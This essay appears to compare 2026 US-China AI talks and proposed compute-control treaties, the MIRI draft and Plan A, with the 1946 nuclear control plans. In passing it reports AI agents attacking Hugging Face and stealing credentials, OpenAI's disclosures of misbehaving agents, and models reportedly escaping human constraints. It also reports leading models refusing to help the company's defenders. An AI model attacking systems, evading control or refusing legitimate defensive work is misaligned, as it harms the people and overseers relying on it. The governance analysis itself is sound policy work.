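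President Xi Jinping was in Washington that week on a state visit. At the end of the visit, the White House announced a "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue", in which the two countries would "exchange views on risks and benefits", and a channel for communicating about incidents. "Super intelligence" is Trump's preferred name for AI in general, not superintelligence in the usual sense. The White House said both leaders had agreed to use the term, but the Chinese government's version calls it an AI dialogue, according to *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), which compares the two. *Urgent* (2026), a bulletin from the Chinese state news agency Xinhua, also uses "AI" throughout.

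Neither government explained what would count as an incident. Berkowitz (2026) notes in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that it was also unclear what each side would have to tell the other. The announcements contained no limits on AI models and no inspections. Michael Kratsios, Trump's science adviser, seemed keen to avoid both. He wrote that dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance", according to Stan (2026) in *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*.

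On 10 November, Bessent told an audience in New York that the dialogue would cover how to assess advanced models before release and how to keep humans in charge of them (EconoTimes, *U.S. and China Plan AI Incident Channel for Advanced Models*, 2026). A week later, the two governments had still not said publicly who would staff the incident channel or what would happen after an alert (EconoTimes, *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear*, 2026).

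Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Trump opposed global regulation of AI, while Xi called for the two countries to deal with its security risks and keep it under human control (EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026)). The next day Bessent said in a television interview that the two leaders had agreed humans should always take part in military decisions that use AI, and that AI should not carry out major military actions by itself (Reuters, in AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026)). Xi had already agreed with Joe Biden in November 2024 that humans should control any decision to use nuclear weapons, so the new understanding extends that one to other weapons. Neither government has explained how it would work (Udinmwen's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge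 of military AI* (2026)). Compliance would be very hard to check, because the rule concerns who makes a decision inside a military headquarters.

The dialogue has therefore met at least once, in September. The second session was due in November, and a Chinese column in Caixin on what the two sides should discuss next, *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026), still described it as due that month on the 24th. It is unclear whether the session took place on time.

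### Do the two governments fear the same thing?

Some Chinese officials and researchers now describe the danger much as Americans do. *What happens when Chinese AI goes rogue?* (Thorbecke, 2026) reports that a Chinese government safety framework includes a warning that AI may begin to accelerate its own development. Singer reports that Shanghai AI Lab has built its own tests for extreme risks, and that an Anthropic co-founder found the results similar to his company's.

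In November, *Qiushi*, the Chinese Communist Party's theory journal, published an essay titled *What practical challenges does global AI governance face?* According to the essay, the most advanced models already show signs of escaping human constraints, and an intelligence explosion could even threaten human survival. Matt Sheehan, who studies Chinese AI policy at the Carnegie Endowment, called it the strongest language on existential risk to appear in such an authoritative outlet. Publishing the essay doesn't commit the Party to any policy, but it prepares readers to accept restraint, or at least doesn't turn them against it.

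The two governments also fear each other, which affects how they interpret the same events. Shortly before the May summit, Mark Beall, a former Pentagon official who works on AI policy, met Party advisers and heads of AI laboratories in Beijing. In Townhall's *Trump Has the Cards for an AI Deal With China* (2026), he describes telling one of them that the United States and the Soviet Union took more than a decade after the Cuban missile crisis to build towards nuclear coordination. The person replied, "That did not end well for the Soviet Union."

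This is one remark from someone Beall does not name, but the worry is easy to understand. The Soviet Union signed arms control treaties with the United States and later collapsed. A Chinese strategist might conclude that such agreements are one way America manages a competitor's decline. Molotov made a similar charge against the Baruch Plan. Beall drew a more hopeful lesson from his meetings. His hosts complained about export controls, limits on renting American computing power and blacklists of Chinese companies, but then asked to move the conversation from competition to managing risk.

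Beijing has dismissed some warnings about AI as "fearmongering" and sees calls to slow down as an attempt to hold China back, Thorbecke writes. Some on both sides have also treated the other's interest in safety as a sign of weakness. In May, Bessent said that China was interested in guardrails because the United States was ahead. In July, Chinese state media and commentators argued that Washington wanted talks because it feared it was losing the race, according to Asia Times (2026).

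Some Americans have given China further grounds for doubt. Former officials told Chow that safety talks would give Washington valuable insight into Chinese advances and vulnerabilities. That is a good argument to give a sceptical Congress, but a government considering whether to let in inspectors fears giving a rival that kind of insight. The incident channel has the same problem on a small scale. A government that reports a runaway model also reveals how capable the model is and where its own security failed, so it has a reason to keep quiet unless the rival is likely to find out anyway.

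The July attack shows that shared alarm can still lead to opposite conclusions. When Hugging Face tried to analyse the intruders' activity, leading American models refused to help because their safeguards could not distinguish a defender from an attacker, so the company used GLM-5.2, a Chinese open-weight model. Chinese experts quoted in *Chinese open-source model helps US system rein in rogue agent* (Chen, Tao and Chen, 2026) took this as proof that open models are valuable and technology barriers futile. In November, Bessent called Chinese models "dangerous", said that attackers were using them, and argued that the best defence was for American laboratories to stay ahead, which would make more alarm about cyberattacks a reason to race.

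Surveys taken before these events suggest that the Chinese and American publics started with very different views of AI. In an Ipsos survey published in 2024, 83% of Chinese respondents agreed that "products and services using artificial intelligence have more benefits than drawbacks", against 39% of Americans. The Chinese sample was more urban and better educated than the country as a whole. In a June 2025 Pew Research Center survey, half of Americans said they were more concerned than excited about the increased use of AI in daily life, and 10% said they were more excited than concerned. Neither question was about runaway AI or international control, and people may worry about jobs or fake videos without wanting a treaty. But an American president who proposed limits on AI would be speaking to a worried public, while Xi would probably have to explain them to a more optimistic one.

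### How 2026 compares with 1945

| | 1945 and 1946 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| How visible the harm was | Two bombs destroyed two cities and killed more than 100,000 people. | Agents took data and credentials. Attackers using AI caused many ordinary breaches. |
| Whether rivals feared the same thing | Stalin seemed unafraid of the bomb or an arms race. | Both governments name misuse and loss of control as dangers, but each suspects the other's motives. |
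| How fast talks began | The Soviet Union agreed to a UN commission 143 days after Hiroshima. | The two governments agreed to talks within two months of Mythos Preview, and to an incident channel 66 days after OpenAI's admission. |
| What the talks could decide | The commission could propose inspection, disarmament and control, for the Security Council to approve. | The dialogue can exchange views, and the channel can carry warnings. |

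The clearest difference is in the harm. Anyone could understand a photograph of Hiroshima, whereas the evidence from Hugging Face consists of server logs and a long technical report. But Americans in 1945 could see the bomb as something that happened to an enemy. In 2026 an American company's agents attacked another American company, which makes it harder to believe that only the other side's technology is dangerous.

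Governments appear to share more alarm about AI in 2026 than they did about the bomb in 1945. Stalin never published anything about the bomb comparable to the *Qiushi* essay. But a government can fear a technology and still want more of it.

How quickly the talks came about depends on the starting date. The Geneva meeting took place about eighteen months after the release of ChatGPT in November 2022, a much longer interval than the diplomats of 1945 needed. Quick talks are also weak evidence of alarm, because the current dialogue, like the UN commission, requires little of either government.

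Its small mandate is a limitation but may also be an advantage. The 1946 commission could discuss every important question but settled none of them, so officials who begin with a telephone line and a definition of "incident" may get further. Singer recommends starting this way, with talks about how to test models for extreme risks and clear limits on what each side reveals. He opposes easing chip controls in return for Chinese safety commitments and thinks a grand bargain is neither realistic nor desirable. He is therefore not an ally of those who want international control, although he wants many of the same first steps.

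### Is alarm building towards a deal?

Someone who thinks so can point to the direction of events. The Geneva meeting of 2024 led nowhere, but a dialogue, a promised incident channel and an understanding on military decisions all followed between May and November 2026. The alarm of 1945 came from one great shock and soon faded. AI incidents keep happening and may renew the alarm every few months, and each time officials will have slightly better ways to respond. An analysis from Fudan University (2026) in Shanghai, written after the May summit, called the long-term prospects for cooperation promising.

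Other governments want to go further. On 30 November Andy Burnham, the British prime minister, called on nations to agree that humans must always keep control of AI, and warned that AI could soon reach a tipping point where it improves itself without human direction. Britain will use its presidency of the G20, a group of large economies, to seek a "Manchester Compact" in 2027. The Prime Minister's Office writes in *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026) that the compact would cover human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial use. Disclosure and independent checks would be an advance on the US–China dialogue. Both the United States and China are G20 members, but Stan reports that the United States has asked the group not to govern AI.

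On the day of Burnham's announcement, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that the company had delayed the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks, until January, to improve security and alignment, meaning how reliably a model does what people intend. The delay is a more credible sign of concern than a speech, because it gives Anthropic's competitors time. But forecasters at the AI Futures Project estimated that it would postpone dangerous AI capabilities by a median of only two to three days. Amodei also said that no incident had prompted the delay, so it is poor evidence that the shock of July changed anyone's mind.

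The less hopeful reading is that governments and companies are learning to live with the incidents. Fortune's *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (2026) reports that OpenAI had published 19 cases of its agents misbehaving by 16 October. A month later, OpenAI released a new flagship model. SAN's *Publicity stunt or Mea Culpa?* reports that two members of Congress responded to the Hugging Face attack with a bill that would require companies to be able to slow or shut down their most powerful systems. California sued OpenAI. The bill and the lawsuit may be sensible responses, but both treat the incident as a matter for American law.

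Meanwhile, the rivalry between the United States and China has continued. Two weeks before Xi's visit, American agencies accused six Chinese companies of large-scale "distillation", training a model on the output of someone else's model. China's foreign ministry called on the United States to stop making unfounded accusations (Global Times' *US should refrain from making unfounded accusations against China* (2026)). Three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the Commerce Department tightened its limits on Chinese access to advanced chips, including chips that Chinese companies rent in other countries. Disputes over chips and export controls remained open after the meeting (Ng's *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (2026)).

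The agreements made so far do little to separate these two readings, because governments would probably have signed them in either case. Suppose an observer began 2026 thinking there was a 20% chance that alarm would lead to a binding deal. Suppose also that small steps like these were 90% likely if a deal was coming and 60% likely if it was not. Having seen the steps, the observer should put the chance of a deal at

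(0.2 × 0.9) ÷ (0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.6) ≈ 27%.

The observer would learn much more from a step that demanded more of the two governments. If they accepted a limit on AI that each could check, and such a step was 50% likely if a deal was coming but only 5% likely otherwise, the estimate would rise from 27% to about 79%. These percentages are invented, but the gap between the two results does not depend much on the exact figures. It arises because governments rarely accept limits they do not mean to keep when a rival can catch them cheating.

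Smaller signs would also help, such as the two governments publishing a definition of an incident, or one of them using the channel to report an embarrassing failure the other had not discovered. Trump and Xi are due to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December, where officials expect to deal with tariffs.

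## Could a control scheme like the 1946 plans work for AI?

The US–China dialogue of 2026 has not yet produced any limits on AI. If the two governments decided to limit it, they could start from two detailed designs. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American organisation that expects superintelligence built with present methods to kill everyone, published a draft treaty in November 2025. The AI Futures Project set out in detail how Plan A would work in supplements to *AI 2040*. The MIRI draft would stop general AI from becoming more capable, possibly for decades, while Plan A would let it improve slowly under joint supervision.

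| | 1946 plans | MIRI draft | Plan A |
|---|---|---|---|
| What governments bring under control first | Uranium and thorium | AI chips | AI chips |
| Who runs the dangerous plants | The Atomic Development Authority | Their present owners, under inspection | Companies, in data centres that both sides audit |
| Where the plants are | Spread among countries | At a few sites that inspectors can reach | Within reach of the rival's forces |
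| Dangerous research | Only the Authority does it | Banned | Published |
| Who acts against a violator | The other countries, with no veto under Baruch's version | The United States and China, together or alone | The rival, by destroying compute |

### What the MIRI draft forbids

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes banning training runs that use more than 10²⁴ arithmetic operations. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ would need approval and monitoring, and smaller ones would need neither. The Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 took about 4 × 10²⁴ operations, so the ban would cover models of a size that companies already train. People could keep using existing models, but MIRI's *Summary* gives a stricter limit of 10²³ operations for post-training, the further training that companies use to improve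 a model after the first stage.

Anyone with more computing power than 16 H100s, a widely used Nvidia chip, would have to keep the chips in a monitored facility. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025. An H100 can do roughly 10¹⁵ operations a second in a number format common in training. If 16 of them ran at half that speed, reaching the ban would take

10²⁴ ÷ (8 × 10¹⁵) = 1.25 × 10⁸ seconds, or about four years.

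An owner who stayed just under the chip limit would therefore struggle to break the ban. But the same chips would pass 10²² operations in two weeks, so the rule on medium-sized runs depends partly on owners reporting their own runs.

The training limit works like the 1946 ban on national uranium mines, because an inspector who found a run of 10²⁵ operations would not have to prove what the model was for. Plan A has no limit this clear, because under it companies keep training better models and governments have to decide which methods are too dangerous.

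### Chips in place of uranium

Chips are easier to control than uranium in one respect, because very few factories can make advanced AI chips, while many countries have uranium in the ground. The United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) puts the Taiwanese company TSMC's share of production at about 90%. TSMC depends on machines that only the Dutch company ASML makes. China has its own source of inferior chips, which Huawei designs and SMIC makes, much as Stalin had his own low-grade uranium ore. Under either design for AI control, though, China would be a member and inspectors would watch SMIC's factories too.

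Finding the chips that companies have already sold is harder. Scott Alexander writes in Astral Codex Ten that most of them are in enormous data centres, and that investigators could trace the rest through the customer records of Nvidia, TSMC and others. The AI Futures Project estimates that the two governments could find 98.5% of existing chips, but no one has attempted such a search.

The team assumes that a cheating government would hide the other 1.5% and use it to train the most dangerous military AI it could. It calculates that this project would take more than a decade to reach an intelligence explosion and a decisive strategic advantage. In a reply that Zvi Mowshowitz reproduces, the designers say a secret project would have about one-thirtieth of the compute that the leading laboratories had before the deal, even if the government had planned the diversion well in advance.

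A similar gap would have mattered more in 1946. A few kilograms of plutonium were enough for a bomb, so a country that hid a small part of a large atomic industry could still have built several bombs. A few hidden chips are of little use, because training a leading model takes thousands. But Scher and colleagues point out that the danger depends on the number of chips outside monitoring, not on their share of the total. If the world's stock grows tenfold before a deal, the missing 1.5% will be ten times as many chips.

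The 1946 consultants hoped denatured fuel would run a reactor but not make a bomb. Scher and colleagues want a counterpart for AI, in the form of tamper-resistant devices on chips that show whether a chip is running a finished model or training a new one. Owners could then use more chips for harmless work with fewer inspections. The devices are at an early stage, and an owner could probably get around them if inspectors did not know where the chips were.

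### An international owner

Neither design includes an equivalent of the Atomic Development Authority, which would have owned the plants. In *International governance of advancing artificial intelligence*, Emery-Xu, Jordan and Trager (2024) ask governments to consider such a body for AI, explicitly reviving proposals from the early nuclear era. Under their "International Monopoly", a single organisation would control the most advanced AI. They think this would need less invasive monitoring than limits on national projects, though it could erode national sovereignty. The consultants of 1946 accepted the same trade-off when they gave up on inspecting national plants.

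Emery-Xu and colleagues think it is too early to tell whether a monopoly would be more feasible than verified limits or a system like the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which keeps a technology from spreading to more countries. They do not claim that a monopoly would be the best choice. They also find no clear case of major powers restricting the development of a powerful military technology that had no ready substitute. This lack of precedent is a bad sign for the MIRI draft and Plan A as well.

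The AI Futures Project wants to avoid a monopoly, so its Plan A has dozens of companies in several countries catch up with the leaders. The team fears that a single group in control of superintelligence could take over the world, and an international body would also be a single group. The Soviet Union objected in 1946 that America's friends would control the Authority. A government in the minority would have more to fear from a body that owned the most capable AI than the Soviet Union had from the Authority.

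### Who discloses first

The 1946 plans required one side to disclose before the other. The United States and China can avoid this because both have AI chips and can declare them at the same time. Large data centres are also hard to hide, so declaring them reveals little.

MIRI suggests reaching its treaty in steps. First, the two governments would promise not to use AI for purposes such as attacking critical infrastructure, and each would start tracking its own chips. Second, they would set up secure channels between senior officials and notify each other before major training runs. Third, they would negotiate limits on training and test ways to verify them together. The incident channel that Washington and Beijing have promised would belong to the second step.

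This time the United States would make the larger sacrifice. Scher and colleagues admit that their agreement would give up the US lead in AI. They estimate that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project told Rodriguez and Cox that the United States should regulate its own companies first and then invite China to match it. He thinks this would be a smaller sacrifice than it seems, because Chinese progress depends largely on American progress and would slow down with it. That is plausible while Chinese companies are mostly following, but less so as they start to lead in some areas, as Moonshot's Kimi already does on command-line tasks.

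### What inspectors would learn

Checking what chips are computing can reveal much more sensitive information than counting them. Under the MIRI draft, a company planning a medium-sized training run would have to report its code, its data and the expected number of operations. American and Chinese inspectors at the site would both have to approve the run. They could read sensitive material only inside the building, under supervision. Scher and colleagues still list leaks among the drawbacks of their plan.

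Emery-Xu and colleagues describe a transparency-security trade-off that is worse for AI than for older weapons. Inspectors can count artillery shells without making them less effective, but a cyber weapon gets almost all its value from secrecy, so a government that lets inspectors list its digital weapons loses most of their value.

Under Plan A, companies would publish how they design, train and align their models, while data centres that serve customers would stay private, according to 80,000 Hours. Chinese inspectors in an American training centre would then have far fewer commercial secrets to steal. But they would still need to check that the company was using the methods it had published, and neither government is likely to publish its military research.

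### Who judges a breach

Baruch wanted punishment that no great power could veto. Under the MIRI draft, either the United States or China could block a finding against itself, because the Executive Council decides unanimously and they are at first its only members. A country accused of cheating has five days to answer. If the council confirms a violation, it can demand more monitoring, make the country surrender chips or call for sanctions.

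MIRI gets around this with a treaty article that lets members act on credible evidence that someone is trying to build superintelligence. They could impose trade restrictions and, as a last resort, carry out narrow cyber or military attacks on the facility. The council would review whether an attack had been necessary and proportionate. This is more realistic than Baruch's scheme, since war was the only real sanction against a great power in 1946 too. It also means that each superpower would judge for itself whether the other was trying to build superintelligence, and the treaty would recognise its right to attack.

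Smaller countries would be worse off. They would have no seat on the council at first, and two governments with seats could agree to punish them. Scher and colleagues defend this arrangement because it reflects who has power over AI, and they would let other important countries join later. India or France might reasonably object to obeying a body it could not influence.

A member could leave the MIRI agreement with twelve months' notice, during which the others could make sure it kept no means of building superintelligence. A government that planned to race to build it would therefore have good reason not to give notice.

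### Destroying compute if the deal ends

Plan A has no comparable council and leaves most disputes to bargaining between governments. Its main protection is "mutually assured compute destruction". The United States would put nearly all its data centres in Mongolia, where China could easily attack them, and China would put its own in Canada. The chips would also need regular encrypted messages from the rival country to keep working. If the United States broke the deal, China would stop sending the messages and destroy the American data centres in Mongolia.

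The 1946 consultants also planned for a breakdown when they proposed spreading plants among countries, but they expected the other governments to keep their plants and start making bombs. Under Plan A, countries would lose the compute they had built up during the deal and be left with about as much as they had before it.

Getting the data centres built might be difficult. The entrepreneur Kyle Corbitt, whom Zvi Mowshowitz quotes, could not imagine Canadian voters accepting thousands of Chinese data centres, especially if they heard that Canada was chosen because the United States could easily attack it. Mowshowitz thinks getting them built would not be especially hard if Canada were paid enough.

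Tom Davidson raises a more serious objection in Forethought's *Plan A's problem with dry tinder*. Plan A holds back software while the world's compute grows about 100-fold by 2033 and another 100-fold by 2040. The AI Futures Project estimates that ten times as much compute makes an intelligence explosion about five times as fast. If the deal collapsed with the data centres intact, the explosion would therefore be about 5² = 25 times as fast in 2033 and 5⁴ = 625 times as fast in 2040. An explosion that would have taken a year without Plan A would take about two weeks in 2033 and 14 hours in 2040.

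A reader who commented on *Plan A’s problem with dry tinder* doubted the shortest times, because some experiments take a week however many chips a company has. This is a good reason to doubt the 14-hour figure. But a collapse that took two months would still leave governments much less time than they would have had without the extra chips.

Plan A is designed to deal with this problem by destroying the compute. Davidson doubts that this would work, because the victim would have to detect cheating within days, then destroy the data centres before the cheater could copy its models elsewhere or defend the sites. Most of all, he doubts that the victim would choose to do it. In the Cold War, each superpower held back from attacking because the other would retaliate. Under Plan A, fear of losing its own data centres would likewise discourage China from destroying American ones. The two countries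 would also have to destroy the chip factories and robots they had built, which by then would make up most of the physical economy.

China would have another reason to hesitate. According to Davidson, it would have a bit more than half as much compute as the United States in 2040, but only a tenth as much if both sides carried out the destruction. If neither did, China would be much closer to the United States than it is now, which is one reason Washington might refuse to sign.

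Davidson suggests a possible remedy, which is to have AI systems bomb the data centres automatically when they detect a violation. That would make the threat more believable, but a false alarm could wreck the world economy before anyone checked it. His other suggestion, which is safer, is for governments to stop building compute and let software improve slowly. They could add chips later if that proved wise, which would be much easier than destroying chips they already had. He concedes that better software could leak to secret projects more easily than hardware could, and that the resulting AI might be harder to understand.

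The MIRI draft has a milder form of the same weakness because it leaves existing chips and factories in place. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that a country could withdraw and start racing quickly, whereas it might need ten years or more if all the chips and the industry behind them were gone. They kept the chips to make the agreement easier to accept.

### Cheaper training and models already downloaded

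Unlike the amount of uranium in a bomb, the compute needed to train a model of a given ability shrinks by two-thirds every year, according to an estimate that Scher and colleagues use. At that rate, a model that takes 10²⁴ operations to train today would take 10²² in about 4.2 years, and anyone could then train it without approval. Sudden advances could shorten this time. By one estimate, the transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the compute required by a factor of 7.2 on its own.

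MIRI therefore wants to lower the limits over time and ban research that makes general AI more capable or cheaper to train. Scher and colleagues think that only thousands or tens of thousands of people can do such research, so governments could interview them and protect whistleblowers. The consultants of 1946 could be less strict about physics research because a physicist needed a mine and a factory to build a bomb. An AI researcher might need only a small computer to test a good idea for an algorithm, so the research ban is the hardest part of the MIRI draft to enforce.

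One commenter on the AI Futures Project's announcement worried that under Plan A someone would publish an algorithm so efficient that limits on data centres no longer mattered. Another replied that even if only the American and Chinese governments knew such an algorithm, each could run it in secret. Alexander accepts that once ordinary university computers can train dangerous AI, no deal will be possible between countries that do not trust each other, but Plan A is supposed to be finished before then.

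Both designs mainly control training, and neither can recall a model that people have already downloaded. Scher and colleagues warned in 2025 that if an existing model could cause a catastrophe just by running, or automate much of AI research, governments would also have to control how people used AI, which would require more invasive measures. Anyone can now download a capable hacking model such as Kimi K3.1 Pro. The MIRI draft still has some use after this release, but each release like it reduces what a treaty could prevent.

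### Private owners and everyday users

Unlike the American atomic plants of 1946, AI chips belong to companies, universities and other private owners. MIRI's limit of 16 H100s is about what a well-funded university laboratory has, and a laboratory with more would have to move its chips to a monitored site. Several critics have called Plan A's chip rules an "Orwellian dystopia" or a "global panopticon", and Alexander responds to them in Astral Codex Ten's *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State*. Scher and colleagues concede that governments could abuse the powers in their draft, but think that a race to superintelligence would give far more power to far fewer people.

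Nobody in 1946 relied on atomic energy for electricity, so closing national plants would have taken little from the public. Many people now use AI every day. Under the MIRI draft, they could keep the models they have, along with narrow uses such as medical diagnosis and self-driving cars, but would go without better general models for years. Under Plan A, models would keep improving, which should make the plan more popular but would also give voters and companies more to lose if their government had to destroy the data centres.

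### What could be ready in time

Better equipment could reduce what inspectors need to see. One option is a network tap, a device that copies the data passing through a cable. nacicankaya's *The Fundamentals and Feasibility of Secure Network Taps* estimates that tapping the connections between a data centre and the outside world would add less than 0.01% to its cost. Tapping the much heavier traffic inside the data centre would add about 0.2 to 1.5%, and would probably have to rely on random samples.

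Cost is therefore a smaller problem than time. *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025), a report from Oxford, concludes that governments could verify compliance with rules for data centres within a few years if they made a serious effort, partly by installing purpose-built hardware. Alexander thinks the equipment for Plan A would take one to two years. Until that equipment exists, the MIRI draft relies on inspectors with continuous physical access to the chips, so the most intrusive inspections would come at the start, when the two governments trusted each other least.

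In *AI 2040* the window lasts only a year or two, so governments that wait until it opens to start building the equipment might miss it. IFP, an American think tank, recommends that the United States use its AI dialogue with China to start preparing verification measures now.

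## Does international control usually come soon after the first demonstration?

In *AI 2040*, governments have a year or two to make a deal after AI alarms them. People who believe that a first demonstration opens such a short window, and that international control must come then or not at all, base this mostly on the Baruch Plan of 1946.

### What one failure can show

Zaidi and Dafoe warn that the failure of 1946 is only one observation. Even if 19 out of 20 attempts at international control succeeded, an attempt picked at random would have a 5% chance of failing. An observer who began by treating every possible success rate as equally likely would lower their estimate of the chance of success only from one in two to one in three after seeing one failure.

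Zaidi and Dafoe also list differences between AI and atomic weapons, several of which affect when an agreement might come. Some suggest a longer wait. AI may do nothing as visible as Hiroshima before governments try to control it. Companies are likely to keep developing AI whatever governments do, and limits would cost more because AI already has great economic value. Another difference is that additional atomic weapons add little once a country can retaliate after any attack, while Zaidi and Dafoe see no obvious point at which more capable AI would stop being worth having.

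Other differences suggest a shorter wait. In their view, today's great powers know more about each other than the United States and the Soviet Union did, and their interests conflict less.

The alarm of 1945 also came at an unusual time, when a terrible war had just ended, people were ready for radical political change, and governments were already setting up the United Nations. Zaidi and Dafoe count these conditions among the reasons the Acheson–Lilienthal Report won support. If they are right, an equally frightening demonstration in a calmer period might open a smaller window.

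### What 43 works take from nuclear history

The bomb is still the most common comparison in research on controlling AI. Hatz searched academic databases and the web for English-language works that explicitly drew on nuclear history, strategy or institutions to give insights into AI risks or governance. The review leaves out works that barely engaged with a nuclear case or theory, made no recommendations, or only wanted to extend existing law to particular uses of AI, such as weapons. The 43 works that remained deal with four problem areas:

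- the early development and control of powerful technologies, including Leo Szilard's attempts to keep research on fission secret before the bomb existed
- international security and strategy, including deterrence and arms races
- international institutions and agreements, including proposals for an AI version of the International Atomic Energy Agency
- safety regulation within countries, including rules on who pays for a nuclear accident

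Critics of the comparison object that a bomb is a single kind of weapon while AI has uses throughout the economy, and that software is much harder to detect than uranium. Hatz accepts these differences but argues that the comparison can still be useful. Nuclear strategy supplies concepts, such as deterrence, that help researchers describe how AI rivalry differs from the Cold War. Researchers can also learn what to avoid from policies that failed and from policies that succeeded but would not work for AI. Plans as radical as the Acheson–Lilienthal Report also make it easier to discuss equally radical plans for AI.

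This is a good defence of studying 1946 for ideas, but it does not help predict how long a window will last, because that would require the two cases to be alike in whatever determines the timing. The 43 works cover fewer than 43 separate cases, since many of them study the same few events. Hatz also finds that recent works tend to focus more on later arrangements, such as the Non-Proliferation Treaty, than on the 1940s.

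### How long other agreements took

| Subject | First demonstration or discovery | Binding treaty | Years | What mattered most |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear tests | 1945 | 1963 | 18 | A crisis, over Cuba |
| Spread of nuclear weapons | 1945 | 1968 | 23 | Rough parity, in that each superpower could devastate the other |
| Use of chemical weapons | 1915 | 1925 | 10 | Parity, since both sides had used gas |
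| Possession of chemical weapons | 1915 | 1993 | 78 | Substitutes, since the superpowers had more useful weapons |
| Biological weapons | 1940 | 1972 | 32 | A substitute, nuclear weapons |
| Ozone layer | 1985 | 1987 | 2 | Substitutes for the harmful chemicals |

The last column is a judgement, and each treaty had several causes. No country in these cases used a monopoly to get a treaty.

The United States, the Soviet Union and Britain began talks on a nuclear test ban in 1958 but could not agree on inspection. By early 1963 the Soviet Union would accept three inspections a year on its territory, and the United States wanted seven. After the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962 had brought the two superpowers close to war, the three countries agreed to leave out underground tests and finished a treaty in less than two weeks in July 1963. Underground tests were the hardest to detect from abroad,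 and both superpowers continued them.

Chemical weapons had the shortest monopoly. Germany released chlorine at Ypres in April 1915, and Britain used gas in September. In 1899, before anyone had seen such an attack, governments had agreed not to fire shells whose only purpose was to spread poisonous gas, but at Ypres the German army released it from cylinders. The Geneva Protocol of 1925 banned the use of gas but allowed countries to make and store it. Italy, which had ratified the protocol, used gas in Ethiopia ten years later.

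The date used for the first demonstration of biological weapons is that of Japan's plague attacks on Chinese cities. Counting from the First World War, when German agents infected animals with disease, would add about 25 years to the delay. Richard Nixon gave up the American biological weapons programme in 1969, when the United States already had a huge nuclear arsenal. The 1972 treaty had no inspectors, and the Soviet Union secretly expanded its own programme after signing it.

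The ozone agreement looks fastest partly because the count starts in May 1985, when British scientists reported a hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica. Chemists had warned in 1974 that gases in spray cans and refrigerators could destroy the layer, which protects life from ultraviolet light. Counting from that warning gives 13 years instead of two. The chemical companies could also switch to making and selling other gases, whereas a government that gives up the most capable AI has no obvious replacement.

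These cases are hand-picked, so they don't give a base rate. The table includes only technologies that eventually got a treaty. Zaidi and Dafoe think the next best comparison with the bomb is the attempts between 1920 and 1945 to put aviation under international control, which left air forces under national control. If there were 20 dangerous technologies in all, and only the ozone case led to a treaty within five years, the rate of quick agreement would be 5%, not the one in six that the table suggests. The actual rate can't be calculated without an agreed list of dangerous technologies, and none exists.

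It is also unclear which event to count from for AI. AI Frontiers' *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* argues that the strategic value of AI is continuous, whereas a country either has a nuclear weapon or does not. At the end of 2026, the United States and China had gone four years without a binding limit on AI, counting from the release of ChatGPT, but less than six months, counting from the attack on Hugging Face.

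### Did agreement have to wait for vulnerability?

*Insights from nuclear history for AI governance* (2025), by Benjamin Boudreaux and colleagues at RAND, an American research organisation, offers an explanation for the long waits. Hatz reports their argument that rivals are unlikely to see a plan as fair if it locks in one country's lead, as the Soviet Union thought the Baruch Plan would. Non-proliferation became possible only when each superpower was vulnerable to the other and both wanted to stop more countries from getting the bomb. They think a broad agreement on AI is unlikely until the major powers share an idea of what a stable balance in AI would be and what they would gain from restraint.

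The superpowers had good reason to fear the spread of the bomb. Robert McNamara, the American defence secretary, thought eight more countries might have it by 1973, including Sweden, Australia and Japan. Many others might follow because the cost could fall by a factor of two to five, according to a document quoted in Asterisk's *The Puzzle of Non-Proliferation*. China tested a bomb in October 1964, serious negotiations began in 1965, and the Non-Proliferation Treaty was ready in 1968.

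The Non-Proliferation Treaty, however, is a poor guide to what the Baruch Plan needed. The treaty allowed the United States and the Soviet Union to keep their nuclear weapons but called for most other countries to go without them. The Baruch Plan would have required the United States to give up its bombs in 1946 and the Soviet Union to give up its chance to build them. Mutual vulnerability may have made the superpowers willing to cooperate to keep other countries from getting nuclear weapons, but not to disarm themselves. For AI, the closest parallel to the treaty is the protocol that American and Chinese officials discussed in May 2026 to keep powerful models from criminals, rather than a shared limit on the two countries' own best systems.

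The Soviet Union could also threaten the United States without matching its arsenal. In 1963 the United States had several times as many warheads, but a Soviet attack could still have killed millions of Americans. China could therefore be behind in AI and still have something to bargain with, if American leaders believed that Chinese AI could seriously harm the United States.

The two countries are already vulnerable to each other's nuclear weapons. In Perry World House's *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), the political scientist James Fearon argues that even AI as capable as people would not change this, though it could put weapons of mass destruction within reach of many more groups. If he is right, neither government needs to win the AI race to survive, and both have a reason to keep dangerous AI from spreading. But a government that believed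 AI could disarm its nuclear forces might think it had to win to survive, and because AI's value does not plateau, it would have no natural point at which to stop.

### The case for acting early

Nuclear arsenals grew while the superpowers waited until they felt vulnerable. According to Zaidi and Dafoe, there were more than 10,000 nuclear weapons by 1959. In *Cold War to Code War* (2024), ControlAI, a group that campaigns for limits on AI, blames the failure of the Baruch Plan for decades of dependence on mutual assured destruction. It lists close calls in 1962, 1983 and 1995. In the 1995 case, Russian leaders briefly mistook a Norwegian research rocket for a nuclear attack. The superpowers' later talks slowed the arms race but at first left existing arsenals largely in place.

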